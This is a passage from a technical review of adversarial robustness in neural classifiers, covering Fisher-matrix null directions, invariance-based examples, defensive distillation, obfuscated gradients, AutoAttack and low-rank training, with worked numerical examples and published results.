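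In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried to train networks against both errors on MNIST. The middle column shows accuracy under PGD at a maximum norm of 0.3, and the last column shows how often the networks' labels matched people's on digits from Tramèr and colleagues.

| Training | Under PGD | Agreement with people |
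| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD examples only | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds of example together | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds together recovered more than half of the lost agreement but lowered accuracy under PGD by about ten points. It worked only with labels from people. The algorithm kept the labels of the original digits, which are wrong whenever an attack has succeeded, and retraining the ordinary network on those labels cut its accuracy on clean digits to 7.9%.

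### Whether these changes count as attacks

Much of this evidence is easy to dismiss as irrelevant to security, because the usual threat model allows only small changes so that the right answer stays fixed. The exchanged images of Jacobsen and colleagues differ from the originals across the whole picture, and late-layer metamers look like noise. Tramèr and colleagues concede that the attack is trivial when the size of the change is unlimited, because any 3 that a network misclassifies as an 8 is an invariance-based example relative to every real 8 that it classifies correctly. For large changes, then, the new term adds little to the statement that the network misclassifies some images.

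The objection is weaker where perturbations within a standard budget can change the right answer. MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are unusually large, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the same problem on CIFAR-10 at the usual 8/255. Their best network had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. They showed the 2,629 attacked images it got wrong to three members of their team and to GPT-4, and judged that 727 no longer fitted their original labels. For 39% of those 727, the network gave the same answer as most of the people, although it was scored as wrong.

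In those cases the network had changed its label in response to a visible change, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A less sensitive network that kept the original label on all 727 would score seven points higher by ignoring changes that people could see. The number is rough because there were so few raters, and it comes from attacks on a very robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on ordinary networks fooled only people who had little time to look.

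A budget isn't needed when the right answer is known by other means. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) used artificial graphs of linked items, where a reference classifier shows when an item's true class changes. Under commonly used budgets, every graph neural network it assessed kept its old prediction for many items after their true class had changed.

More recent tests make small, natural-looking edits to pictures of familiar objects. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models that answer questions about images by showing them pictures such as a five-legged puma and asking whether the animal had four legs. All five were right on every unaltered picture, but their average accuracy on the altered ones was 25.11%, below the 50% expected from guessing. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked the small model Qwen-3B to count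 such parts in 197 pairs of original and edited pictures. It was right on 138 of the originals, but for 131 of those it gave the same answer after the edit had changed the correct count.

It would be hard to exclude these edits as unnatural, but they don't show that the models have null directions there, because a model's probabilities can shift without changing its answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, removing the background raised counting accuracy by 21 points, so at least some information about the extra parts must have reached the models.

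## Whether null directions stay null over larger steps

Some researchers expect null directions to protect a network and others see them as a weakness, but both groups assume that an image can move some distance along a null direction without changing the output. The derivation of the Fisher matrix supports this only for very small steps, and real perturbations have a finite size.

### A null direction that flips the class

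Suppose a two-class model has two inputs, and the difference between its logits is

s = −0.8 + x₁ + 4x₂²

The model picks the first class when s is positive and the second when s is negative. At the origin s is −0.8, so the model picks the second class. The gradient of s is (1, 8x₂), which equals (1, 0) at the origin, so x₁ is the sensitive direction there and x₂ is the null direction. A step of 0.5 along x₁ raises s only to −0.3, and the model still picks the second class. A step of 0.5 along x₂ raises s to 0.2, and the model switches to the first class.

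The Fisher matrix ranks the two directions correctly for short steps. A step of length t adds t to s along x₁ and 4t² along x₂, so x₁ has the larger effect until t reaches 0.25. The shortest perturbation that changes the answer is about (0.125, 0.41), with a length of 0.43. More than nine tenths of its squared length lies along x₂, the direction that is null at the origin. An attacker who used only x₁ would need a step of length 0.8.

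For a step δ of any size, the exact change in the logits is

z(x+δ) − z(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x+tδ)δ dt

Here t runs from 0 at the original input to 1 at the perturbed one, and the integral adds up the first-order changes along the straight line between them. If δ changes the class probabilities, it must be non-null somewhere on that line, but not necessarily at the start. For finite steps, this is the correct form of Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's inference about attacks. In the example, with δ = (0, 0.5), the slope of s is 2t, which increases from 0 at the start to 2 at the end. Its average of 1 accounts for the whole rise in s.

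Equal outputs at the two ends of a step don't imply that the step is null along the way. From (0, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), s falls by 1 and then rises by 1, so the output is the same at both ends, but the step is non-null at almost every point in between.

A null step can be longer before it matters if the gradient changes slowly. Suppose the gradient of s changes by at most M per unit of distance. After moving a distance r along a direction that began as null, the slope in that direction is at most Mr, so a null step of length ε changes s by at most ½Mε². A step of the same length along the gradient changes s by about gε, where g is the gradient's length. The null step can therefore have a comparable effect only once ε is around 2g/M, which is 0.25 in the example, where g is 1 and M is 8. Training that shrinks g without shrinking M allows shorter null steps to matter.

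### Surfaces of constant output

In the example, the level set through the origin is the parabola x₁ = −4x₂², and the null direction is its tangent at the origin. An input can move any distance along the parabola without changing the output, but a straight step along the tangent leaves the parabola immediately. To stay on the parabola as x₂ goes from 0 to 0.5, x₁ must fall from 0 to −1.

Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I*, prove a general version of this. They define the length of a path through the input space as the distance the network's output travels as the input moves along the path. The output stays constant along a path, giving it zero length, if and only if the path's direction is null at every point. So an input that keeps following null directions, recomputed as it moves, stays on its level set. The result holds for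 any ordinary measure of distance between outputs, since they all give the same null directions.

Where the rank is constant, the null spaces at neighbouring inputs fit together into smooth surfaces, each a connected piece of a level set. Their dimension is the number of input dimensions minus the rank, so for an MNIST classifier of rank nine it is 775. A straight step in a null direction can still change the model's answer, as it does in the example, even though the rank there is one everywhere.

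Benfenati and Marta assume smooth activation functions and full-rank weight matrices, and conclude that the network's rank is the same at every input. The conclusion holds if no layer is wider than the one before it. A wider layer maps its inputs onto a surface inside a larger space, and at some points a later layer can be insensitive to movement along that surface. For example, the output of a network with two inputs and five hidden units can have a peak, where every input direction is null.

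### Following a surface in short steps

In a companion paper, Benfenati and Marta (2021), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*, describe an algorithm that traces these surfaces. At each point it finds a null eigenvector, reverses the eigenvector if it points back the way the path came, and takes a short straight step along it. They tested the algorithm on a small sigmoid network trained to compute exp(x₁² + x₂² − 2), whose level sets are circles. (A closed level curve must have a peak or a trough inside it, so this network's rank can't be constant either.)

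The first path started at (0.25, 0.25) and consisted of 1.5 million steps of length 2 × 10⁻⁶. The output stayed at 0.154072, with errors below one millionth. The path was 3.0 long, more than the circle's circumference of 2.2, so the input went all the way round. With steps of 0.05, the path followed the circle for only the first few steps and then drifted off.

Pythagoras' theorem explains the difference. A straight step of length δ along the tangent of a circle adds δ² to the squared radius, so over a path of fixed length, halving the step size halves the total increase. The squared radius starts at 0.125. The 1.5 million tiny steps add about 6 × 10⁻⁶ in total, while 150 steps of 0.05 add 0.375, which doubles the radius. A single tangent step of 0.5 adds 0.25, which raises the function from 0.153 to 0.197.

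A null step may also push some pixel values outside the allowed range. Benfenati and Marta warn that moving the point back into range generally takes it off the surface. Most background pixels in an MNIST digit are already at zero, so almost any null step needs this correction.

### Edges in ReLU networks

A ReLU network's logits are linear within each region where the same units are active, so a null step has no effect until it reaches the region's edge. One can calculate where that happens. Within the region, the signal entering unit i is a linear function aᵢ·x + bᵢ, so a step of length t along the unit vector v switches the unit when

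t = −(aᵢ·x + bᵢ)/(aᵢ·v)

The smallest positive value over all the units is the length of the exact null step.

For example, the output r = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is 1 at the point (0.5, 0.5). Along the null direction (1, −1), x₁ increases by as much as x₂ decreases, so r stays at 1 for a distance of 0.71, until x₂ reaches zero and its unit switches off. Beyond that point, r rises with x₁ and reaches 1.5 at (1.5, −0.5). The level set r = 1 continues past the same point, but it bends to follow the line x₁ = 1.

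A direction can also stop being null because a unit switches on. *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (Benfenati and Marta, 2024) gives the example of a function of three inputs that computes ReLU(3x₁). The level sets are planes and the rank is one where x₁ is positive, but the output is always zero where x₁ is negative, so every direction there is null. From x₁ = −0.1, a step of 0.5 along x₁ still raises the output from 0 to 1.2. An inactive unit contributes nothing to the Fisher matrix, so the matrix does not reflect how close the unit is to switching on.

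Benfenati and Marta treat each surface of constant output as ending at the edge of its region. This is correct for the output of a single ReLU layer, since switching a unit changes that layer's activities, but it is wrong once a later layer combines the units, as the bent level set of r shows. Because of this error, their algorithm stops when it detects a sudden jump in the matrix, even though the surface may continue on the other side.

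Novelli and colleagues prove that, for almost every choice of weights in a ReLU network, the space of sensitive directions changes abruptly somewhere, unless it is the same at every input. To obtain smooth surfaces, they treat every direction as null at the edges, and call this adjustment immaterial because the edges have zero volume. That is reasonable for a single image, but a straight step can cross many edges, and a result that holds only between edges does not constrain the output on the far side.

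Three units with two inputs can divide the plane into up to seven regions, and a layer of 256 units with 784 inputs can create up to 2²⁵⁶. These upper limits don't measure how far a typical image is from the nearest edge of its region or how much the gradient changes there.

### Moving real digits along null directions

The surfaces for an image classifier are far too large to map. Benfenati and Marta calculate that a grid extended in every null direction of an MNIST image would have about 10²³²⁹ points after ten rounds, so they take a random walk instead, choosing a random combination of null directions at each step. In a convolutional network with 98% accuracy, 1,000 such steps added noise to a 0 and a 5 but left their probabilities at 99.78% and 99.64%. A walk with the same settings along sensitive directions turned a 4 into a 9, and the probability of a 4 fell from 99.70% to about 30%.

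This confirms that the two kinds of direction differ, but the distance covered is uncertain. The step parameter was 10⁻⁴, so if each random vector had length one, the whole path was at most 0.1 long. That is less than a twentieth of the average fooling perturbation of 2.11 that Zhao and colleagues found on MNIST. The vectors were probably longer, because the walk from 4 to 9 changed the picture so much, but the algorithm doesn't set their length.

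Grementieri and Fioresi study surfaces that follow the sensitive directions and cross the level sets. Such surfaces need not exist, even where the rank is constant, but the paper proves that they exist for a ReLU classifier with a softmax output. This is easy to see within one linear region, where the logit gradients are constant, so the surface is flat and has at most C − 1 dimensions.

In their MNIST experiments, they could connect every pair of digits they tried by a path along such a surface, passing through ambiguous shapes. They conclude that the whole dataset lies on one surface, which they call the *data leaf*. When they moved a digit off the leaf along null directions, it became noisy and then unreadable, but the network still gave its original class a high probability. Their theorem requires constant rank, which they expect only before training is complete.

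High confidence in the same class is a weaker result than an unchanged output. More importantly, neither MNIST experiment compares null directions with directions chosen at random from the whole input space. With ten classes and 784 pixels, at least 98.9% of the squared length of a random step lies in null directions on average. Networks tolerate random noise well, so a step in a random null direction should do little harm even if some null directions are dangerous. An attacker would look for the null direction that changes the output most.

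### A second step

In *Canonical foliations of neural networks* (2022), Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel designed a two-step attack to exploit these changes of direction. The first step follows the top eigenvector of F, as in the one-step spectral attack of Zhao and colleagues, but uses only part of the budget. The attack then recomputes F at the new point and takes a second step along the new top eigenvector. They published a revised version of the paper in 2024 as *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations*.

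The first test used XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Its labels alternate around the four corners of the unit square. The trained network has a singular point near the centre of the square, where the gradient vanishes and every direction is null. The level curves bend most sharply around this point.

The formula s = −(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), which is positive when exactly one input is above one half, has the same geometry. Suppose an attacker starts at (0.60, 0.55) with a budget of 0.3. A single step of that size along the gradient ends at about (0.47, 0.28), where both inputs are below one half, so the label is the same as at the start. If the attacker instead moves 0.18, recomputes the gradient and moves the remaining 0.12, the attack ends at about (0.64, 0.37), where the label has changed. From (0.60, 0.60), the gradient points through the centre and no step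 along it changes the label, but a step of just over 0.14 along the null direction does.

Tron and colleagues attacked 5,000 random points in the square, using 60% of the budget for the first step. At best, the two-step attack raised the fooling rate by about half a percentage point over the whole square and by almost one point in the strongly curved centre. Some of this gain may come from the one-step attack overshooting. In the example from (0.60, 0.55), a single step of 0.1 would have changed the label, but the step of 0.3 went too far and failed.

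Tron and colleagues attacked a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST with budgets from 0 to 10. With small budgets, the second step of their attack made little difference because a straight line was accurate enough. The two-step attack was clearly better with medium budgets, but its advantage shrank with large ones, which they attribute to their approximations becoming inaccurate at that distance.

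They take these results as confirmation that curvature matters for robustness. Their theoretical formula for the second step contains the curvature explicitly, but the attack in the experiments recomputes F instead. The conclusion is still reasonable for XOR. With two classes, the top eigenvector always lies along the gradient, so recomputing it helps only if the gradient has turned. But an ordinary two-step gradient attack would follow the same directions, so the gain doesn't depend on using the Fisher matrix.

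The MNIST result is harder to interpret, because with ten classes the top eigenvector can turn while every null direction stays null. Within one ReLU region, the Jacobian J in F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J is constant. The first step changes the probabilities p, which can make a different rival class the most promising target. The top eigenvector then turns but stays in the span of the same few sensitive directions. Tron and colleagues don't report how much of the second step lies in the original null space, which would show whether null directions had become useful.

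The attack may also have exceeded its budget. It is supposed to satisfy ‖v + w‖ ≤ ε, where v and w are the two steps, but for an approximate version of the attack on XOR, Tron and colleagues set ‖v‖² + ‖w‖² = ε². Under this rule, if the first step uses 60% of the budget, the second can use 80%, and two steps in nearly the same direction cover almost 1.4ε. It is unclear from the paper whether the reported experiments used this rule. If they did, the extra length alone could explain gains of half a point.

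### How much changes within a usual budget

The estimate 2g/M could be used to determine whether null directions stay null over larger steps for a given image, but none of these papers measures M for an image classifier. The indirect evidence differs depending on who chooses the direction.

Steps in randomly chosen null directions seem to stay nearly harmless at the usual perturbation budgets. Fawzi and colleagues treated the decision boundary as flat and predicted the length of the shortest perturbations that fool a network in random subspaces to within 10%. At a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, Zhang and colleagues found that the quadratic formula left out a KL divergence of at most 0.0017. Reducing a two-class prediction from 0.9 to 0.5 takes a KL divergence of 0.37, about 200 times as much. But neither group searched the null space for the most harmful step.

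Paiton and colleagues found about fifty short, mutually orthogonal perturbations per image for a CIFAR-10 ResNet, which suggests that an attacker can do better. The Fisher matrix at the original image has at most nine sensitive directions, so if we scale fifty such perturbations to length one, their squared components in the sensitive space add up to at most nine. On average, at least 82% of a perturbation's squared length therefore lies in directions that were null at the original image.

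In some cases that null part may have no effect on the output and be present only because the search forces each new perturbation to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. But some of it must affect the output, since in a linear model the search would have ended after nine perturbations. A direct test would search only the null space of each image for the step of length 0.5 that changes the output most, then compare the fooling rate of these steps with that of an unrestricted attack.

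There is even less evidence for transformers. The directions that the first matrix removes from each image patch, which Liu and colleagues used, stay null at any distance. After that matrix, attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so the logits aren't linear within regions and null steps generally aren't exact, however short. Benfenati and Marta extend their theory to networks with skip connections, but when they adapted a transformer that predicts a power plant's output, they replaced its attention block with a recurrent one. After a walk of 1,000 null steps, the modified network still predicted 469.69 megawatts.

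*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision models* (2023) covers image transformers as well as convolutional networks. According to Benfenati and Marta, its method constructs straight paths between different images to which a model gives the same label. A constant label along a long straight path is only weak evidence that null directions stay null, because the probabilities can change a good deal before the label does.

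## Whether a Fisher matrix near zero shows that a network is robust

Curvature can make a null direction matter after a long enough step. Confidence causes a different problem: it can make a dangerous direction look almost null, even in a model whose logits are exactly linear. As in the earlier two-class examples, the largest eigenvalue is

λ = p(1−p)‖∇s‖²

where p is the probability of the first class and s is its log odds, the difference between the two logits. As the network grows more confident, p(1−p) shrinks exponentially with s, and λ usually shrinks with it. Zhang and colleagues treat this as good news. When one class has a probability close to one, they write, the small Fisher matrix indicates a "stable and robust region". But the boundary may still be close.

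### Multiplying the logits by four

Suppose a linear two-class model has log odds with a gradient of length 5, and an input lies at distance 1 from the boundary. Suppose we then multiply all the logits by 4.

| | Original | Logits × 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log odds at the input | 5 | 20 |
| Length of the log-odds gradient | 5 | 20 |
| Probability of the other class | 0.0067 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.166 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
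| Distance to the boundary | 1 | 1 |

The rescaled model assigns every input the same label as the original. Rescaling raises the squared gradient 16-fold but reduces p(1−p) by a factor of about 3.2 million, so the eigenvalue is roughly 200,000 times smaller. In both models, a step of length 1 along the gradient reaches the decision boundary. For the rescaled model, the formula ½ε²λ gives a KL divergence of 4 × 10⁻⁷ for this step, but the true value is 0.69.

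The Jacobian of the logits is misleading in the opposite direction, since it makes the rescaled model look four times as sensitive. The distance to the boundary is |s|/‖∇s‖, which is 5/5 = 1 before rescaling and 20/20 = 1 after. Computing it requires both the logits and their gradients.

Writing r for that distance and substituting ‖∇s‖ = |s|/r gives

λ = p(1−p)s²/r²

Since p depends only on s, so does the numerator. It reaches its maximum of about 0.44 when p is about 0.92, and approaches zero as the logits grow or shrink toward zero. In a linear two-class model, the boundary is therefore at most 0.66/√λ away. This limit is 1.63 for an eigenvalue of 0.166 and about 730 for an eigenvalue of 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is too loose to be useful when the actual distance is 1. Because the bound only limits how far away the boundary can be, a small eigenvalue doesn't show that a network is robust, though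 a large one does show that it is vulnerable.

### Defensive distillation

Researchers once widely mistook small gradients for robustness. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed *defensive distillation*, which trains two networks of the same design. The first network learns from ordinary labels, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities. During training, both divide their logits by a constant T, the *temperature*, before the softmax. After training, the second network is used with T set back to 1.

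Distillation at T = 100 reduced the success rate of an attack that changes a limited number of pixels from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The average gradient size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. Papernot and his co-authors attributed the robustness to these small gradients. They expected training at a high temperature to encode a lower sensitivity in the weights, which would persist when T returned to 1. But in the same paper they warn that limiting sensitivity to infinitesimal perturbations does not solve the problem, because it constrains the network only very near the training examples.

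Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a simpler cause. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay large after the division is removed. On MNIST, the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. This is the rescaling example with a much larger factor. If the log odds rise from 5 to 500, the probability of the other class falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as zero, and the gradient that an attack would follow is also zero.

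Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before computing gradients and made two other small changes to the attack. It then succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, changing 36.4 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network and changed 45 pixels. They caution that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network.

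Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), attacked distilled networks through the logits and succeeded every time. Distillation increased the average Euclidean length of the perturbations from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The paper calls this almost no added value, which is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the length nearly doubled. But even a doubling is tiny compared with the reduction in the gradients, which Papernot and colleagues put at up to 10³⁰. Dividing the logits by T did not make every attack work. The fast gradient sign method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a modified version.

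### Defences that hid their gradients

Other things besides confidence can hide a gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Each was reported to withstand attackers with full access to the network, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, wrong, random or numerically unusable, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness reported for them.

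One of the seven, *thermometer encoding*, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually doesn't alter the row, so the derivative of the output with respect to the pixels is zero at almost every image. At these images the Fisher matrix has rank zero and every direction is null, yet a slightly larger change can flip a digit in the row and alter the output.

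The defence's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% at a maximum-norm budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as usual but replaced the steps with smooth ramps when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%. For a version that combined the encoding with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone.

They list five signs that an attack is failing because the gradient is unusable:

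- One-step attacks work better than attacks that take many steps.
- Attacks without access to the gradient work better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget don't succeed on every image.
- Random search finds adversarial perturbations where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

The published results for thermometer encoding already showed the second sign. Perturbations made for a different network reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%.

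Athalye and his co-authors warn that the signs may not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat them as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, since a network can hide its gradients without showing all five signs. Overconfidence can interfere with the second sign in particular, because an attack that only observes probabilities needs no gradient but still gets little information from probabilities that barely change.

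### The present standard

The usual first check is still AutoAttack, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms. One of its four attacks removes the effect of rescaling by design. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, replaced the cross-entropy loss in that attack with a ratio of logit differences:

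−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss aimed at particular wrong classes.

One CIFAR-10 network, from a 2019 paper by Atzmon and colleagues, had 81.30% accuracy on clean images and 79.67% under the attack that uses cross-entropy. Its accuracy fell to 41.16% under the attack whose loss is unaffected by rescaling the logits, and to 40.22% under all four AutoAttack attacks together. Croce and Hein found that the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value of this network, and that dividing the logits by a constant made an ordinary PGD attack much more effective. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers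 had reported for 48 of 49 networks without random components, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test. A defence also needs testing against an *adaptive attack*, one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues that includes adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and a check that each attack has run long enough to converge. Researchers also still check for the warning signs. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports that its attacks grow stronger with more steps and larger budgets, and that the gradient-free attack is the weakest of AutoAttack's four, as it should be.

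Automated screening is also improving. *Auto-ART* (2026) combines three signals, including the gap between attacks with and without access to the network's internals, and its rankings agree fairly well with AutoAttack's (a rank correlation of 0.82). It leaves open which tests should be mandatory before a model is certified as safe.

### Confidence in eigenvalue scores

Zhang and colleagues' alternative score, the average of 1/λ, is especially sensitive to confidence. Their two-class approximation gives

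λ ≈ e^(−m)‖∇m‖²

where m is the difference between the two logits. The reciprocal therefore contains e^m, and each extra unit of m multiplies an image's contribution by about 2.7 if the gradient stays the same. This may explain VGG16's extreme score. With a gradient of length 5, a single image with a logit difference of 21 would be enough to produce it. The explanation is an inference from the formula, not a finding of the paper.

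The attacks in that comparison also succeeded least often against VGG16, but the PGD result is only weak evidence that the network was more robust. PGD normally follows the cross-entropy gradient, so overconfidence could reduce both the eigenvalue and the attack's success rate without moving the decision boundary. The CW attack works on logits, so its low success rate is better evidence of robustness. Neither result shows how much of the difference in eigenvalues comes from confidence.

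Even the average of λ is hard to interpret on ordinary images, because Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory predicts that any well-trained network has small eigenvalues for images well inside a class, whether or not it resists attacks.

### Controlling for confidence

The eigenvalue can still be informative when confidence is held fixed. In λ = p(1−p)s²/r², fixing p also fixes s, so λ is inversely proportional to the squared distance r². If two linear models are equally confident about an image and one has a quarter of the other's eigenvalue, its boundary is twice as far away. A fair comparison of networks would therefore match images by predicted probability or, better, by the difference between their top two logits, which doesn't round off when probabilities approach one.

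Another control is *temperature calibration*, which divides all the logits by the constant that makes the probabilities fit held-out data best. In the linear example, dividing by 4 undoes the rescaling and restores the eigenvalue to 0.166. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested this control in attacks on language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They made a model overconfident by rescaling its logits, which changed none of its answers. Its accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 20.42% to 59.29%. They then used a calibrated copy to find adversarial reviews, and the overconfident model's accuracy on those reviews was 20.45%.

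Raina and colleagues found the same illusion in a method intended to make models robust. A form of adversarial training that normalises gradients seemed to give 61.07% accuracy under attack, but this fell to 23.08% after calibration. Making a model extremely underconfident also hindered the attacks, as the linear formula suggests. Calibration did not correct this, so they had to search directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best.

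Calibration uses one constant for the whole network, so some images remain far more confident than others. A correction for each image avoids this. With two classes, dividing λ by p(1−p) recovers ‖∇s‖², and the estimated distance to the boundary is

r ≈ |s| √(p(1−p)/λ)

This gives 1 for both models in the table. With more than two classes, one can compute |s|/‖∇s‖ for the predicted class against each rival and keep the smallest result. These estimates need only the logits and their gradients, so the Fisher matrix adds little to them after the correction.

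Correcting for confidence does not help with thermometer encoding, because the logit gradients themselves are zero. In an ordinary network, the estimated distance to the boundary depends on the gradient staying roughly constant all the way there. A successful attack has neither limitation, because it finds a point on the other side of the boundary, and the boundary can be no farther away than that point.

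## What happens to robustness when training changes the rank

Two trained networks differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show whether rank itself matters. Several groups have instead changed the rank during training and then attacked the resulting network. Most of them changed the rank of the weight matrices, or of a layer's activities across a whole dataset, rather than the rank of the Fisher matrix at a single image. Those ranks are only loosely connected to the Fisher matrix's rank. In a network without skip connections, a layer's rank limits the rank of the whole Jacobian, but a CIFAR-10 classifier's Fisher matrix has rank at most nine, and it can still have that rank after a layer is cut from rank 512 to rank 64.

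### Measuring the change

Exact rank is a poor measure of what training does. Suppose a layer's Jacobian has singular values 2, 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, so the eigenvalues of JᵀJ are 4, 1, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.0001. If training sets the smallest eigenvalue to zero, the rank falls from five to four, although the layer was already barely sensitive in that direction, with an eigenvalue only 1/40,000 of the largest. Rounding error could also hide the change in rank. The table compares other measures using the same values.

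| Measure | Calculation | All five eigenvalues | Smallest set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact rank | Number of non-zero eigenvalues | 5 | 4 |
| Condition number | Largest singular value ÷ smallest non-zero one | 200 | 20 |
| Nuclear-to-Frobenius ratio | Sum of singular values ÷ square root of the sum of eigenvalues | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Stable rank | Sum of eigenvalues ÷ largest eigenvalue | 1.3 | 1.3 |
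| Entropy rank | Exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 95% count | Fewest eigenvalues that make up 95% of the sum | 2 | 2 |

The last four measures are versions of effective rank, and losing the direction barely changes them. They aren't interchangeable, because for nine equal eigenvalues the nuclear-to-Frobenius ratio is 3 and the other three are 9. Much of the work on low-rank weights relies on the condition number, which doesn't measure how many directions there are.

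Noise can also inflate measures such as effective rank. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) treats each image as a matrix of pixel values. Independent noise on every pixel raised the image's effective rank far more than noise of the same energy confined to the image's own subspace.

Like exact rank, none of these measures depends on scale, so multiplying all five eigenvalues by 100 would leave the whole table unchanged.

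### Training towards lower rank

The largest reported benefit comes from Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*. They trained ResNets so that a late layer's activities, taken over all images, would lie close to a space of few dimensions. An extra matrix W of limited rank learns to reproduce the activities a, and the training loss includes the average error

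‖Wᵀ(a + b) − (a + b)‖²

where b is a learned shift. The network can reduce this error by producing activities that a low-rank matrix can reproduce. It could also do so by shrinking all its activities towards zero, so another term in the loss keeps their length close to 1. The finished network doesn't use W.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 trained this way kept 78.5% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255 in maximum norm, compared with 31.0% for a ResNet-50 trained normally. At 20/255, the accuracies were 76.6% and 4.5%. Both networks were 95.4% accurate on clean images, and neither had adversarial training.

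The low-rank network was much less robust than this. Sanyal and colleagues suspected that low rank might hide the gradient, so they also tried perturbations made for the ordinary network. These reduced the low-rank network's accuracy to 56.8% at 8/255 and 20.6% at 20/255. An attack without access to the network lowered accuracy more than one with access, which is a warning sign of an unusable gradient.

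Even the ordinary network's 31.0% looks too high. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2019) measured 0.00% for an ordinary ResNet-18 with the same number of PGD steps and budget. The low-rank ResNet-18s of Sanyal and colleagues don't show the warning sign, but their gain was smaller, from 26.7% to at most 37.6%.

Two of the paper's comparisons suggest that reducing the rank was not what improved robustness. A network with an explicit low-rank layer in the same place, under the same rank limit, was no more robust than an ordinary one. Sanyal and colleagues think that such a layer blocks useful gradients early in training. Limiting only the largest singular value of each weight matrix gave 43.8% accuracy under attack at 8/255, while a method that also reduced the stable rank gave 37.6%.

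Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that adversarial training lowered the nuclear-to-Frobenius ratio of some weight matrices, most clearly the first one in a small MNIST network. They then tried to get the same robustness without adversarial images by penalising rank directly. Their penalties were the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) and the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours matrices with many zeros.

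At a maximum-norm budget of 0.05, attacks fooled the ordinary networks on almost every image. The penalties reduced the fooling rate substantially on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), though less than adversarial training did. The strongest penalty on Fashion-MNIST lowered clean accuracy from 90.41% to 83.99%.

This experiment can't separate the effects of rank and weight size. Halving every weight halves both penalties and leaves the rank unchanged, so the penalties favour small weights as well as low rank. The paper's theorem doesn't separate them either. For a linear two-class model whose data lie in a subspace, it shows that removing the weights' component outside that subspace never reduces robustness, provided the remaining weights are at least as sparse. The model has rank one before and after, and any gain in robustness comes from a smaller sum of absolute weights.

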